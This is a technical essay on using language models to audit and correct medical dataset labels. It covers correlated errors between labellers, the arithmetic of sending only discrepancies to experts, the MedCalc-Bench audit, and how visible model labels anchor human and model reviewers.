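Running one model several times is simpler, since the builder doesn't need a second supplier. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) labelled each radiology report five times and kept the majority answer, partly to make omissions less likely. Ye and colleagues also used five runs in their first check of MedCalc-Bench.

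Taking the majority answer from five runs corrects most random errors, but it reinforces errors the model makes consistently. If the model overlooks a sentence in one run out of ten, independently each time, the majority will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if it takes "millimetric lymph nodes" to mean lymphadenopathy in nine runs out of ten, the majority will be wrong 99% of the time.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), four models scored medical students' case summaries five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time, with a kappa between runs of at least 0.99, but matched the experts' scores only 71% of the time even with the best instructions. The researchers had set the model to vary its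 output as little as possible, which makes voting across its runs almost pointless.

Rewording the instructions between runs is a tougher check, but it misses errors that the model repeats under every wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2, a small open model, chose the same wrong answer under all five wordings on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. It was the most consistent model in the study and the least accurate. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but a vote among their runs also misses the ones they make.

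### Low agreement in one category

Without a written rule, a vote can't settle whether a 6-millimetre lymph node counts as lymphadenopathy, and an expert can settle it only by choosing a rule. The radiologists who reviewed CT-RATE seem to have agreed with GPT-5.4 on lymphadenopathy largely because they also counted only enlarged nodes. A reviewer who counted any mentioned node would probably have agreed with many of the original labels.

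*Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* (Kokash, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining the labelling rule can resolve some disagreements between a model and an expert. Kokash and colleagues matched descriptions of pregnancy outcomes to terms in standard medical vocabularies. They instructed GPT-4o to accept a term if it meant the same as the description or something broader, and to reject anything narrower. A physician judged the same 1,401 pairs, and the two agreed on 92%. In 18 pairs, the physician had accepted a term that the model rejected. One of these matched a record of "severe" bleeding in the brain to a term that specified "Grade IV". After the rule was explained, the physician withdrew 11 of the 18 acceptances. Those 11 disagreements came from different understandings of the rule, so relabelling under the old wording would not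 have resolved them.

In 98 of the discrepancies, the model accepted a term that the physician rejected. Of those terms, 57 were too narrow, even though GPT-4o's instructions ruled out such terms, so the model needed clearer examples or a second check. Only 27 of the 98 pairs referred to different conditions.

For a category like lymphadenopathy, the builder should read a few dozen discrepancies before sending thousands to an expert. If most involve the same ambiguous wording, and the model consistently marks as positive what the original labels mark as negative, or the reverse, the category needs a clearer definition first. For example, a report might count as positive only if it describes a node as enlarged or gives a diameter above a stated limit. The model can then relabel the whole category at little cost. The original labels still follow the old definition, so agreement no longer means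 that both labellers applied the same one. Experts therefore need to check some of the agreed items as well.

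## Sending only the discrepancies to experts: work saved and errors missed

Selective re-annotation corrects only the errors that show up as discrepancies between the two labellers. The number it misses depends on how accurate the labellers are and how often they make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic for yes/no labels

In a dataset where every label is yes or no, let *a* be the share of items with a wrong original label, *b* the share with a wrong model label, and *c* the share with both labels wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong labels for the same item must match, so the items counted in *c* look like any other items on which the labels agree.

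A discrepancy arises when exactly one label is wrong. The original label alone is wrong on *a* − *c* of the items, and the model label alone on *b* − *c*, so

share sent to the expert = (a − c) + (b − c) = a + b − 2c

If the expert settles every discrepancy correctly, only the shared errors remain:

share of items with an error that nobody sees = c

Suppose there are 1,000 items, with *a* = 10% and *b* = 5%. If the labellers make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the items. If they tend to fail on the same items, *c* might be 3%.

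| | Independent errors (c = 0.5%) | Correlated errors (c = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original label is wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Only the model label is wrong | 45 | 20 |
| **Sent to the expert** | **140** | **90** |
| **Both labels wrong, never seen** | **5** | **30** |
| Both labels right | 855 | 880 |

The correlated case leaves six times as many errors, but it looks better to the builder because agreement is 91% instead of 86% and the expert has 50 fewer items to read. Two mistakes on different items produce two discrepancies, while two on the same item produce none, so less disagreement can mean more hidden errors.

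The procedure still improves the labels in both cases. The final labels are 99.5% or 97% correct, compared with 90% for the original labels and 95% for the model's. But the builder can't tell from the discrepancies how many errors remain. A discrepancy rate of 9% fits both the correlated case and error rates of 6% and 3% with no shared errors. To tell these apart, the builder needs an audit sample, in which experts label some of the agreed items.

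Agreement with the original labels is also a poor way to choose a model. If the two columns of the table represented two equally accurate models, a builder would probably prefer the second because it matches the existing labels more often. Rewriting the instructions until the model matches those labels may also make it repeat the original labeller's mistakes.

When there are more than two possible answers, two labels can both be wrong and still disagree. Park and colleagues' radiologists found that neither label was right in 15% of the disagreements they settled. If the two labels are wrong on shares *a* and *b* of the items, both wrong on a share *d*, and wrong in the same way on a share *s*, the expert receives a share *a* + *b* − *d* − *s* of the items, and only the errors in *s* go undetected.

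### How often labellers make the same mistake

The correlation between two labellers' errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as they fall on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate the rate of shared errors:

c = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is 0.065, so a *c* of 3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.38. The correlation can be at most 0.69, because *c* cannot exceed the smaller error rate, 5%.

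A correlation of 0.38 is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference. The error correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In the example above, that range would give 16 to 44 shared errors.

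All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%). On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their labels would not have flagged the errors. On the remaining 22 of the 51 items, the models gave at least two different wrong answers, so these items would have counted as discrepancies.

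Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of the more accurate labeller's errors that a second labeller exposes by disagreeing, which is 1 − c / min(a, b). In the example, this share is 90% with independent errors and 40% with correlated ones. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using two kinds of small classifier that read each model's internal activity. The average shares were 39% and 43%, close to the example's 40% for correlated errors.

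These measurements compare models with other models on general tasks, whereas original medical labels often come from a person or a rule-based program. In one medical comparison, on the fully labelled skin-lesion photographs in DermArtifactDB, the 74 shared errors outnumbered the 57 discrepancies, which implies an error correlation of at least 0.70. Some of those 74 may reflect a different definition of a feature, such as a dark corner, rather than a failure to see it.

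Ambiguous items are one reason labellers make the same errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models to repeat the text labelling from 14 political science studies. The models agreed with people more often on tasks where people agreed with each other, which suggests that unclear texts and unclear rules cause trouble for both. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items are so unclear that each labeller picks one of two labels at random, and that the original labeller makes another 50 mistakes elsewhere. The error rates are again 10% and 5%, but now both labellers are wrong by chance on about 25 items, and an agreed label on an unclear item is as likely to be wrong as right.

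Models can also share a bias. Kohli found that the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent voters would be. Human disagreement on each item explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% when difficulty was graded more finely. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only a sixth of all items.

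In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one kind of classifier, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, shared errors were slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The individual error rates were around 20%, high enough for many errors to coincide by chance. Choosing a different family may help more when errors are rarer. If the two models had error rates of 10% and 5%, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from about 29 to 22 per 1,000.

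Adding more models has limits too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17, though differing wrong answers would still have revealed an error.

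### Workload by label and by report

Expert work depends on what the expert has to read. A chest X-ray report has 13 labels in CLEAR's scheme. If each has a 5% chance of a discrepancy, independently of the others, the chance that a report has at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup> = 0.49

For 1,000 reports, that makes 650 discrepancies among 13,000 labels, spread over about 487 reports. The expert would have to open almost half of the reports, even though the builder could say that 95% of the labels need no review. At 40 seconds each, the pace of Fink and colleagues' radiologists, reading them would take 5.4 hours instead of 11.1 hours for all 1,000, a saving of about half. By the same formula, the 96.4% agreement in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* would leave 48% of reports with a discrepancy in at least one of 18 findings.

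Real discrepancies tend to cluster in the same reports, because a badly worded report or a careless labeller causes several at once. If the same 650 discrepancies occurred three to a report, the expert would open only 217 reports.

After opening a report, the expert can settle only the disputed labels or relabel all 13 conditions. Relabelling takes longer but can also correct some shared errors. Suppose that 1% of the labels, or 130 of the 13,000, are shared errors. If discrepancies on different conditions are independent, 46% of these errors are in reports with a discrepancy on another condition. An expert who relabels every opened report from scratch would correct about 60 of the 130, while one who looks only at the disputed labels would correct none. It therefore matters which of Jiang and colleagues' two accounts of the radiologist's review is right.

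### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Ye and colleagues had 1,047 test items to check, each a patient note with a request for a medical score or measurement, and three physicians to help. They divided the work into three stages and gave the physicians only the last.

In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the existing labels for errors. It had access to web search and received each note and question with the original label, the values GPT-4 had extracted, and the scoring rule. Ye and colleagues told it to flag only clinically meaningful errors. They ran it five times per item and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. Of the 1,047 labels, 279 (26.6%) met this threshold, across 40 of the 55 medical calculators. A physician checked seven of the flagged labels in his own field and agreed with the model on all seven.

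Some of the errors were obvious. In one case, GPT-4 had mistaken a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, another blood protein, which never reaches that level. The note gave no albumin value, so the score could not be calculated, yet the label was −2.75. Another question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

In the second stage, the same model received only the note and the question, and either computed a new score or marked the question as unanswerable from the note. Ye and colleagues again ran it five times and accepted an answer if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. This produced new labels for 887 items and deferred 160, which in effect excluded those 160 from the corrected test set. Of the 887 new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the question as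 unanswerable. These 286 discrepancies make up 27.3% of the full test set.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the original labels are probably wrong. They expect the true figure to be higher because the deferred items are hard. But their calculation treats every discrepancy as an error in the original label, and the physicians later found that some of the original labels were right, so the true figure could also be lower.

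The two stages produced similar totals, 26.6% and 27.3%. Ye and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because both stages used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model misinterpreted a scoring rule, it could flag a correct label in the first stage and compute a wrong replacement in the second. The two stages could also have picked out different items despite their similar totals.

For the third stage, Ye and colleagues ranked the items by how far the two labels differed, placing unanswerable questions at the top, and drew 50 from the ranked list. One physician recomputed each score, usually without seeing either label. The new label matched the physician's answer in 37 cases (74%, 95% CI 60–84%), and the original label matched it in 10 (20%, 95% CI 11–33%). Neither label matched in at least three cases.

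| Group | Items | Recomputed by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new labels agree | 601 | 0 |
| Discrepancies | 286 | 50 |
| Deferred, no settled new label | 160 | 0 |

The physicians' review therefore covered less than selective re-annotation normally would. The other 236 discrepancies received the model's label without an expert decision. If those labels were wrong as often as the ones the physicians checked (26%), about 61 of them would be errors. To reduce this number, Ye and colleagues read the model's reasoning when a physician contradicted a new label. If the model had misapplied a scoring rule, they also corrected the items the physicians had not checked that used the same rule.

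#### What 50 disputed items cannot show

All 50 items came from the discrepancies, so they cannot be used to estimate the shared errors among the 601 agreed items. Ye and colleagues estimate the average relative error across the whole test set as 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. To do this, they assume that the original label is perfect on every item without a discrepancy, which favours the original labels in the comparison but sets *c* to zero. They also treat the 160 deferred items as though their labels agreed, although these items have no settled new label to compare.

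The 50 cases do not necessarily represent the other 236 discrepancies either. They came from a list sorted with the largest differences first, and from calculators that suited the three physicians' specialties. A gross error like the albumin mix-up is easier to settle than a score off by one or two points. Fifty cases are also too few to test 55 calculators separately.

Only one physician answered each item, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, and the physicians' comments suggest that it matters. In eight of the listed cases, the notes cover a changing illness but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Other answers depend on which guideline is used. For example, a patient taking 80 mg of methadone a day receives the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under older US guidance and 376 mg under the current version. The answers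 matched the physician's in 74% of cases, and the mismatches therefore include both the model's errors and questions with more than one defensible answer.

#### Effects on scores and training

On the 887 settled items, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Physicians had recomputed only 50 of those 887 answers, so the increase partly measures agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

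In the training experiment, the model trained on the new labels scored 13.5 points higher than the other model on the 50 physician-labelled cases (95% CI 10.6–16.6). That interval seems too narrow to account for which cases were chosen, and probably reflects variation between saved versions of the two models. On three other medical tests, the model trained on the new labels averaged only about one point higher. The new labels were probably better for training, but how much they helped depends heavily on the test.

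### Routing by model confidence

A builder without original labels can send experts the items on which the model is least confident. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) tested this on chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained four copies of a small open model, each to find one type of phrase: anatomy, findings that are present, findings that are absent, or uncertain findings. The models gave each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers used half of the test data to choose a separate threshold for each type. On the other half, they accepted a text without expert review if at least 90% or 95% of its predicted phrases passed their thresholds.

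The match score measures quality as the number of correct phrases divided by the total number of correct, spurious and missed phrases. The results below are for the loosest thresholds and a strict set under the 95% rule.

| Thresholds | Accepted unread | Match score of accepted texts | Match score of texts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 228 of 255 (89%) | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| Strict | 140 of 255 (55%) | 0.919 | 0.772 |

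Confidence separated easier texts from harder ones. But even with strict thresholds, about 8% of the phrases counted in the accepted texts were spurious or missed, and no expert would see them. Some of these errors may be small differences in where a phrase begins or ends, because the score requires an exact match.

Shetty and colleagues describe the result as automatic labelling of 55 to 90% of reports, but the 255 "reports" appear to be sentences, since the whole test set has 511 sentences from 100 reports. A typical report has four or five sentences. If each sentence independently had a 55% chance of being accepted, every sentence would be accepted in only 5 to 9% of reports. With the loose thresholds, this would rise to 57 to 64%. Sentences in the same report resemble each other, so the true shares are probably higher, but an expert who must read whole reports would still save much less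 time than the published figures suggest.

Confidence scores are also poor at catching omissions, because a phrase that the model overlooks has no score and so cannot trigger a review of the text. The model for findings that are present missed 23% of them. Comparing the model's labels with existing ones has the advantage that it would expose such an omission if the original labeller had recorded the finding.

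Uncertain findings never reached the lowest target match score, 0.80. Shetty and colleagues write that they therefore sent every text with a predicted uncertain finding to review. But their results list a threshold of zero for uncertain findings, which would accept all of them without review, so it is unclear whether the published counts follow this rule.

Another way to measure confidence is to run the model many times and count how often it repeats its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 runs on a graduate-level science test. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the runs on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For a smaller version that reasoned step by step, 28% of the answers at that level of agreement were wrong. Both models are now old and the questions were hard, so the error rates would be different for radiology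 reports. But anyone who accepts answers because the model repeats them should first check the error rate at the chosen cut-off.

### Routing by type of evidence

If experts already know which kind of label a model gets wrong, they can review those labels directly. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model labelled whether texts indicated a sensitive diagnosis and cited its evidence. A blinded reviewer checked a random sample of 300 texts and found that 19 of the model's 51 positive labels were wrong, but that the model had missed no diagnoses.

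An annotator also reread every positive label that rested on symptoms alone. Of 186 such labels in the reference data, 118 (63%) changed to negative, as did 890 of 1,084 (82%) in text that other models had written. In the MedCalc-Bench review, the physicians contradicted only 26% of the new labels, even though those were among the most disputed items. This selection rule needs no second labeller, but it finds only the type of error it was designed to find.

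### Several models against one person

If people have already labelled the data, a builder can limit further review to labels that several models unanimously contradict. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) examined 74 such cases in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. Medical experts had judged whether language models' written answers to exam questions were correct, and in each of these cases seven AI judges all disagreed with one expert's verdict. A senior physician then reviewed the disagreements.

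Three cases dropped out because the official answer was out of date, so the expert and the judges had worked from a faulty reference. One of the six experts accounted for 28 of the remaining 71 cases, and that expert's verdicts on control questions had also differed from the others'. The rule is therefore useful for finding an unreliable labeller.

It also revealed errors that all seven judges shared. The judges accepted 14 answers that contained the expected fact but made a mistake in an unnecessary detail, while the experts rejected all 14. Fourteen answers, possibly including some of the same ones, used a medical term that doesn't exist, and the experts rejected 12 of them. The judges were too strict when an answer responded to a reasonable reading of the question that the official answer did not cover. They rejected all 20 such answers, while the experts accepted 19.

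Lasik and colleagues classify the causes but don't count how often the expert or the judges were right. Their examples still show that seven matching verdicts should not automatically replace a person's. Four of the judges came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and their errors were probably correlated. Kohli calculates how many independent votes such a panel is equivalent to as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and seven to 2.1.

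Requiring unanimity also sends fewer items to the expert. For their main results, Lasik and colleagues used a single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its kappa of 0.649 with the experts on 743 answers implies about 116 disagreements. The seven-judge rule leaves 43 cases after excluding the unusual expert's verdicts and the outdated questions, assuming that the 74 were all the cases of this kind. That is well under half the work, but a wrong human label goes unreviewed if even one of the seven judges makes the same mistake.

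### Looking for errors among the agreed items

All of these rules leave some labels unread, but a builder can search those for errors without reading them all, for example by testing each labeller for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and no expert is needed to detect it. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers didn't contradict each other.

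For medical labels, the builder could ask whether a report supports a finding of pleural effusion and, separately, whether it fails to support one. Exactly one of the two statements must be true, so "present" and "absent" would not work for a report that never mentions effusion. The method also requires both labellers to answer again. A program can do this, but the radiologist who labelled the reports years ago probably cannot.

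Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to rank agreed claims by how likely they were to be shared errors. Errors made up 31 to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 5 to 18% of a random selection. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. A simpler ranking, based on how strongly each model's internal activity indicated that a claim was true, did better on familiar data. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a stronger reader is the best way to find a weaker reader's shared errors. A builder can run a newer model over the agreed items and send the new discrepancies to an expert, although errors that the newer model also makes will remain hidden.

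## Whether the expert sees the model's label

An expert can review a discrepancy without seeing the model's label, accept or change that label as a draft, or choose between the two labels. CLEAR's radiologist worked blind, the MedCalc-Bench physicians mostly did, and the CT-RATE reviewers chose between two visible labels.

Hiding the model's label gives the most independent answer, but the expert has to work out every label from scratch. Showing it may save time but risks anchoring the expert's judgement to it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A model's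 label is a much better guide to the answer than the wheel was, so some of its influence on an expert may be justified.

### How far suggestions move the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how suggested labels affected 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about Covid-19 and chose from 20 themes, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as the same line marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

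The unaided workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81 to 87%, depending on the format. Unaided workers applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw the text suggestions applied it to 19. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen the text suggestions.

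The workers failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, so they had not just stopped reading. People also disagree about themes like these, and the suggestions may have helped workers notice some that the unaided workers overlooked. But labels that GPT-4 helped to produce are not an independent test of GPT-4, even if they are better.

Specialists' labels can shift just as much toward the model's. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels in view. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them, and agreement rose for all four experts. Four people and four interviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect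 elsewhere.

In an earlier stage of the same study, four experts drew up the list of topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list ended with 12 topics, mostly by grouping and deleting its suggestions, while the two who started without a list ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

### Time saved by showing a draft

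*LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for showing experts the model's labels. Annotators with medical training marked every medication in 216 hospital discharge summaries, along with its dose, route, frequency and duration. An expert corrected draft labels that came either from another person, as is usual, or from Google's PaLM 2. Goel and colleagues scored both procedures against existing reference labels that neither had influenced.

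| Procedure | Minutes per document | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 216 documents** | | | |
| Person, then expert | 26.7 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| PaLM 2, then expert | 11.3 | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| **93 documents first labelled by an expert** | | | |
| One expert, unaided | 16.2 | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| PaLM 2, then expert | 12.0 | 0.914 | 0.885 |

The draft cut the time by 58%, but much of that saving came from replacing one of two people. Compared with a single expert working unaided, whose labels were about as good, the saving was 26%. A builder planning to use one expert per item should expect a saving closer to 26%.

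The model's draft also affected the final labels. Goel and colleagues had tuned PaLM 2 to mark too many phrases rather than too few, because annotators can delete a phrase faster than they can add one. After correction, the labels that began with PaLM 2 had slightly higher sensitivity and slightly lower precision than those that began with a person, apparently because the experts had left some of the surplus phrases in place.

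For *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports under three arrangements. Drafts from earlier software also made the work faster, with little difference in quality, but someone first had to spend time adapting the software to Australian records.

Choi and colleagues' experts averaged 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted. The expert who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, had the smallest rise in agreement with GPT-4, so speed alone is not a sign of anchoring.

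Schroeder and colleagues' workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. The type of task probably matters too. Starting from a draft saves a lot of work for an annotator who has to find and mark dozens of phrases, but very little for one who reads a short passage and ticks a box, because the suggestion adds to the reading. Deciding whether a report describes pneumonia is closer to the second kind of task.

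Studies that time annotators working from draft labels should also account for practice, since annotators get faster as they go. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* describes a suitable design. Participants worked unaided, then with partial drafts, then with full drafts, and finally unaided again, so that the last round would show whether they had improved with practice.

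### Whether experts catch wrong suggestions

A rise in agreement with the model could come from better labels or from copied mistakes. To tell which, researchers need suggestions they know to be wrong. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) varied the quality of the suggestions they gave to 18 clinicians from nine US medical institutions. Each clinician spent about eight hours marking medical terms in patient notes and matching them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

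In one form of help, the clinician marked a term and then saw ten possible concepts for it. The clinicians generally noticed when none of the ten fitted and searched for a better concept. They were more likely to settle for a poor match when they would expect the list to contain the right concept for that term.

In the other form, the software had already marked and matched some of the terms. The clinicians still corrected wrong concepts, but they were slightly more reluctant to reject terms that should not have been marked, and they added fewer terms of their own. In exit surveys, they described their work as thorough and mentioned no change. Clinicians who had shown more skill at the task were no less susceptible to these effects.

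An expert reviewing a pre-labelled X-ray report is probably better at catching a wrong label than a missing one. On a form with 13 fixed conditions, a finding that the model overlooked appears as "not mentioned", which looks like a completed answer. A draft that marks too much, like Goel and colleagues', at least shows the expert the doubtful findings. But the expert then has to reject the extra labels, which Levy and colleagues' clinicians were somewhat reluctant to do.

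Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. Social science students sorted tweets about pandemic measures into four categories. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students given suggestions from a fixed model. The second group accepted 73% of all suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so their trust did not grow with exposure. Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical.

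The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The model had been trained on the expert-labelled tweets, including those 60, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the group did. The steady rejection rate is better evidence. A model of the same kind was right on only 68% of expert-labelled tweets held back from training, so careful students would have rejected many of the model's suggestions on new tweets. Beck and colleagues also removed one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet. That student was in a third group, whose suggestions were updated during the work.

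Evidence from medical experts is also mixed. Beck and colleagues cite three studies, including one on clinical trial announcements, that found no measurable bias in expert annotators. Levy and colleagues point out that most such studies had only two to four annotators and measured their overall agreement, which can hide how they responded to wrong suggestions.

A recent comparison, *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. Two pathologists corrected a language model's drafts for 893 pathology reports and labelled 196 of the reports again without the drafts. Across 93 combinations of annotator, organ and question, kappa was unchanged in 72, higher with the drafts in 14 and lower in seven, with an average difference of 0.015. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

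It is unclear whether each kappa compares the two pathologists with each other or one pathologist with the final labels. If the latter, the comparison is partly circular, because the final labels came from the work done with drafts. The pathologists may also have remembered reports they had already labelled. A more direct test would score the model against both sets of labels for the same 196 reports. If it scored clearly higher against the set made with drafts, the drafts had influenced the pathologists.

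### Drafts on every item and drafts on disputed items

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in the quality of the suggestions and the kind of question. Chow and colleagues' model matched the final labels on 92% of fields, most of which concern facts stated in the report, so a pathologist who accepted every draft would have produced similar labels to one who checked every draft. Schroeder and colleagues' themes leave more room for judgement, and GPT-4 often disagreed with the unaided workers, so its suggestions could change many labels. The role of expertise is less clear, because the labels from Choi and colleagues' specialists also moved a long way towards the model's.

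Selective re-annotation lowers the quality of suggestions, because the model is wrong much more often on discrepancies than on the whole dataset. In the earlier example with independent errors, the model label was wrong on 50 of 1,000 items (5%), but on 45 of the 140 discrepancies (32%).

Suppose that a correct label on the screen prevents a slip on 5% of the items where it appears, and that a wrong label misleads the expert on 20%. These rates are invented, but they show how the balance changes:

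| Model label shown on | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes caused |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 5% of 950 = 48 | 20% of 50 = 10 |
| 140 discrepancies only | 5% of 95 = 5 | 20% of 45 = 9 |

With the same expert and model, showing the model's label on every item improves the result, but showing it only on discrepancies makes the result worse. In that example, the nine mistakes the visible label causes would also outnumber the five shared errors. A study in which experts corrected drafts for a whole dataset, such as Goel and colleagues', is therefore poor evidence that experts can safely see the model's label on disputed items.

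A builder can measure how much seeing the model's label influences experts by randomly assigning discrepancies to blind or visible review. If experts agree with the model's label in 60% of blind reviews and 75% of visible ones, seeing the label changes about 15% of decisions. A second expert can then check a sample from both groups to find out whether those changes were improvements.

### Showing both labels

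Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people might follow a suggestion less closely if they also saw alternatives, but they did not test this. Two conflicting labels at least give the expert a reason to check the report. They may also save time by narrowing the search, since an expert who sees "absent" and "uncertain" for pneumonia knows to look for a hedged phrase.

When an expert knows that the model's yes-or-no label disagrees with the original, showing both labels adds little to showing one. An expert who sees the model label "present" can infer that the original label was "absent". The main new information would be which source each label came from. This could add another bias, for instance if the expert assumes that a new language model must be better than an old program. The builder can avoid this by leaving out the sources and randomising the order of the two labels.

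When there are more than two possible answers, both labels can be wrong, as Park and colleagues' radiologists sometimes found, so the expert also needs a way to reject both. An expert who had to choose one of the two would record an error in every such case. Even with a "neither" option, rejecting both takes more effort than choosing one of the labels shown.

A compromise is to have the expert commit to a blind answer before seeing the labels. The expert can then correct a slip, and the builder keeps both answers. This takes at least as long as blind review, so it suits small test sets better than large training sets.

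### A language model as the reviewer

Some builders have a second language model review the labels before any expert does. In the first stage of the MedCalc-Bench audit, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each original label while checking it for errors. Seeing the label can anchor a model's judgement, as it can an expert's.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the items into three categories, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. Without the old label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222. When its instructions included the wrong label and a note that this was a repeat attempt, it corrected 25. The note alone did not reduce corrections, so the label probably caused most of the drop.

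The researchers also planted wrong labels on the 219 items that the old classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of them (10%). A warning to ignore the earlier verdict reduced this to seven of 163. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the old classifier's real mistakes when it could see the classifier's labels (23%) than when it could not (30%).

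In a separate test, eight models graded 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven of them gave lower grades on average when they saw a low earlier score, even though the researchers had chosen that score at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average drop, 0.71 points. Newer models may behave differently, but the builder can avoid the risk by leaving out the earlier label. Leaving it out adds almost no time for a language model, although a human expert may work faster from a draft.

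### What blind review still reveals

Even when both labels are hidden, an expert who receives only discrepancies knows that two labellers disagreed on every item. This could lead the expert to look for difficulties in a plain sentence, or to choose "uncertain" more often than in ordinary work. None of these experiments measured this effect.

If agreed items are mixed into the queue, the expert can no longer tell which items are disputed, but has more to read. At 40 seconds each, 140 discrepancies take about an hour and a half. Adding 140 agreed items doubles that to about three hours, still well short of the 11 hours needed for all 1,000. Adding fewer agreed items takes less time but makes the disputed ones easier to guess. With 35 agreed items among 140 discrepancies, an expert who guessed "disputed" every time would be right 80% of the time.

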